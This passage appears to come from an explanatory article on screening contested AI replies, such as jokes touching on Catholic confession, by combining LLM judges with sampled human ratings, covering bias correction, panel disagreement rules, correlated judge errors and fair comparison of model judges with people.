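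The report should also include the question, the recruitment method, the decision rule, the members' reasons and any second vote. It must not name the members, because naming the members of a unanimous group reveals how each of them voted. The developer should not expect the report to win over people who dislike the outcome. When Pan and colleagues tested reactions to moderation decisions, agreement with the decision mattered far more than who had made it.

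### Screening thousands of replies

Convening twelve people for each of 10,000 replies is impractical, but models can judge every reply while people judge a sample. The sample needs to be random if the developer wants to estimate how many replies users would accept. To decide what to do with individual replies, the developer also needs to find the ones that the models are likely to get wrong.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, sets out a method for making the estimate. When people rate a simple random sample, it amounts to:

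estimate = average model rating of all replies + average of (human rating − model rating) in the sample

If the models predict 70% acceptance across all the replies, but in the sample they predict 71% and people accept 62%, the estimate is 70 − (71 − 62) = 61%. The correction works even if the models are badly biased, because people judge a random sample of the replies.

How much human work this saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model ratings predict. Kim calculates that at an R² of 0.70, 2,000 model ratings and 65 human ratings are as informative as 200 human ratings alone. At an R² of 0.10, 182 human ratings are needed by the same formula. No number of model ratings can bring the human ratings needed below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 180 at an R² of 0.10.

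Models may save even less human work on contested outputs. If every joke in a batch would please exactly 60% of users, nothing about a joke helps predict whether a randomly chosen rater will accept it. R² is then zero, and the models save no human work. A developer should measure R² in a pilot and have people review a larger share of the types of reply that models predict badly. In one of Kim's examples, the cheapest plan has people review 33 of 500 outputs that models predict well and 61 of 500 that they predict poorly.

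The developer does not have to decide in advance how many human ratings to collect. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that randomly selects outputs for human rating as they arrive and stops once the estimate is precise enough. Its confidence intervals remain valid however often the developer checks them.

### Objections and agreement that need checking

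When a panel decides individual replies, one model's objection should be enough to send a reply to human reviewers. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave three models factual claims with evidence on both sides and let them answer "conflicting". On 150 such claims, the majority still chose one side 28 times. Xu could examine all three votes in 27 of those cases, and in 13 of those 27, two models had outvoted a third that declined to take a side.

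Xu also tried having the panel return "conflicting" whenever any model gave that answer. This raised the share of conflicting claims that the panel identified from 77% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%. For jokes, a similar rule would send more replies that hardly anyone minds to human review.

If people reviewed only the outputs on which models disagree, they would miss objections that no model raises. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded Thai bar exam answers. The official rules did not say how to grade a correct conclusion that left out a decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. None of the models matched the third examiner's interpretation.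 A panel of models could likewise accept a joke unanimously and miss an objection that many Catholics share.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) offers a way to check suspicious agreement about facts. Three models first judge claims known to be false, without any reference material. The method then measures how strongly the models' mistakes are correlated, and how much more often all three accept the same false claim than independent judges would. If both measures are high and chance is an unlikely explanation, the same models use a trusted reference to recheck every claim that a majority accepts, while claims that the majority rejects stay rejected.

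In a test on claims with altered numbers, a majority of the models accepted 42.7% of the false claims. Rechecking only the claims on which the models disagreed reduced this to 20.1%, and the models had accepted all of those remaining claims unanimously. Rechecking every accepted claim reduced it to zero, but the panel accepted only 58.1% of the true claims because this method never rechecks rejected claims. Rechecking every claim led the panel to accept all the true claims and none of the false ones, but it took about twice as many checks.

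The results depend on good references. When a simple search tool supplied a one-sentence reference for scientific claims, false acceptances fell from 21.1% to 1.6%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to 29.5%. Zhou and Lin did not show that any naturally occurring set of claims was safe to leave unchecked.

A developer could use this method to check what a joke implies about penance, since reference books cover that subject, but not to check whether the joke is acceptable. The closest equivalent for that question would be to send people, including practising Catholics, a random share of the jokes that every model accepts, and to increase that share if they often object. Nobody has tested this extension of the method from facts to values.

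### Choosing the screening models

Model judges may favour answers from their own company's models. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes a judge when it would score a model from the same company. It uses the median of three scores, or the mean of two when one judge is absent. That switch can change a result by itself. If three judges score the confession joke 4, 4 and 0, the median is 4, but excluding one of the judges that gave a 4 leaves a mean of 2. A substitute judge from another company would avoid the problem.

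The developer also has to test the models against people, and the usual test can mislead on contested outputs. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of software documentation and code in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. Researchers often compare a model with the median of several people's ratings, then compare its score with how well those people agree with one another. On items chosen because people disagree, that agreement is low, so the model can appear to be the better judge. He, Shan and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the others. By this comparison, the best models from the original studies scored below people overall on all three sets of ratings.

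A model that represents a minority well can still fail a fair comparison with the whole panel. In simulations for *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can replace human raters, a model that followed the smaller of two groups rarely passed when the larger group dominated the ratings. A model that answered at random could pass when people hardly agreed. A developer who wants to know whether a screening model detects what Catholics object to therefore has to compare its answers with Catholics' votes separately, and needs far more than three Catholic panelists.
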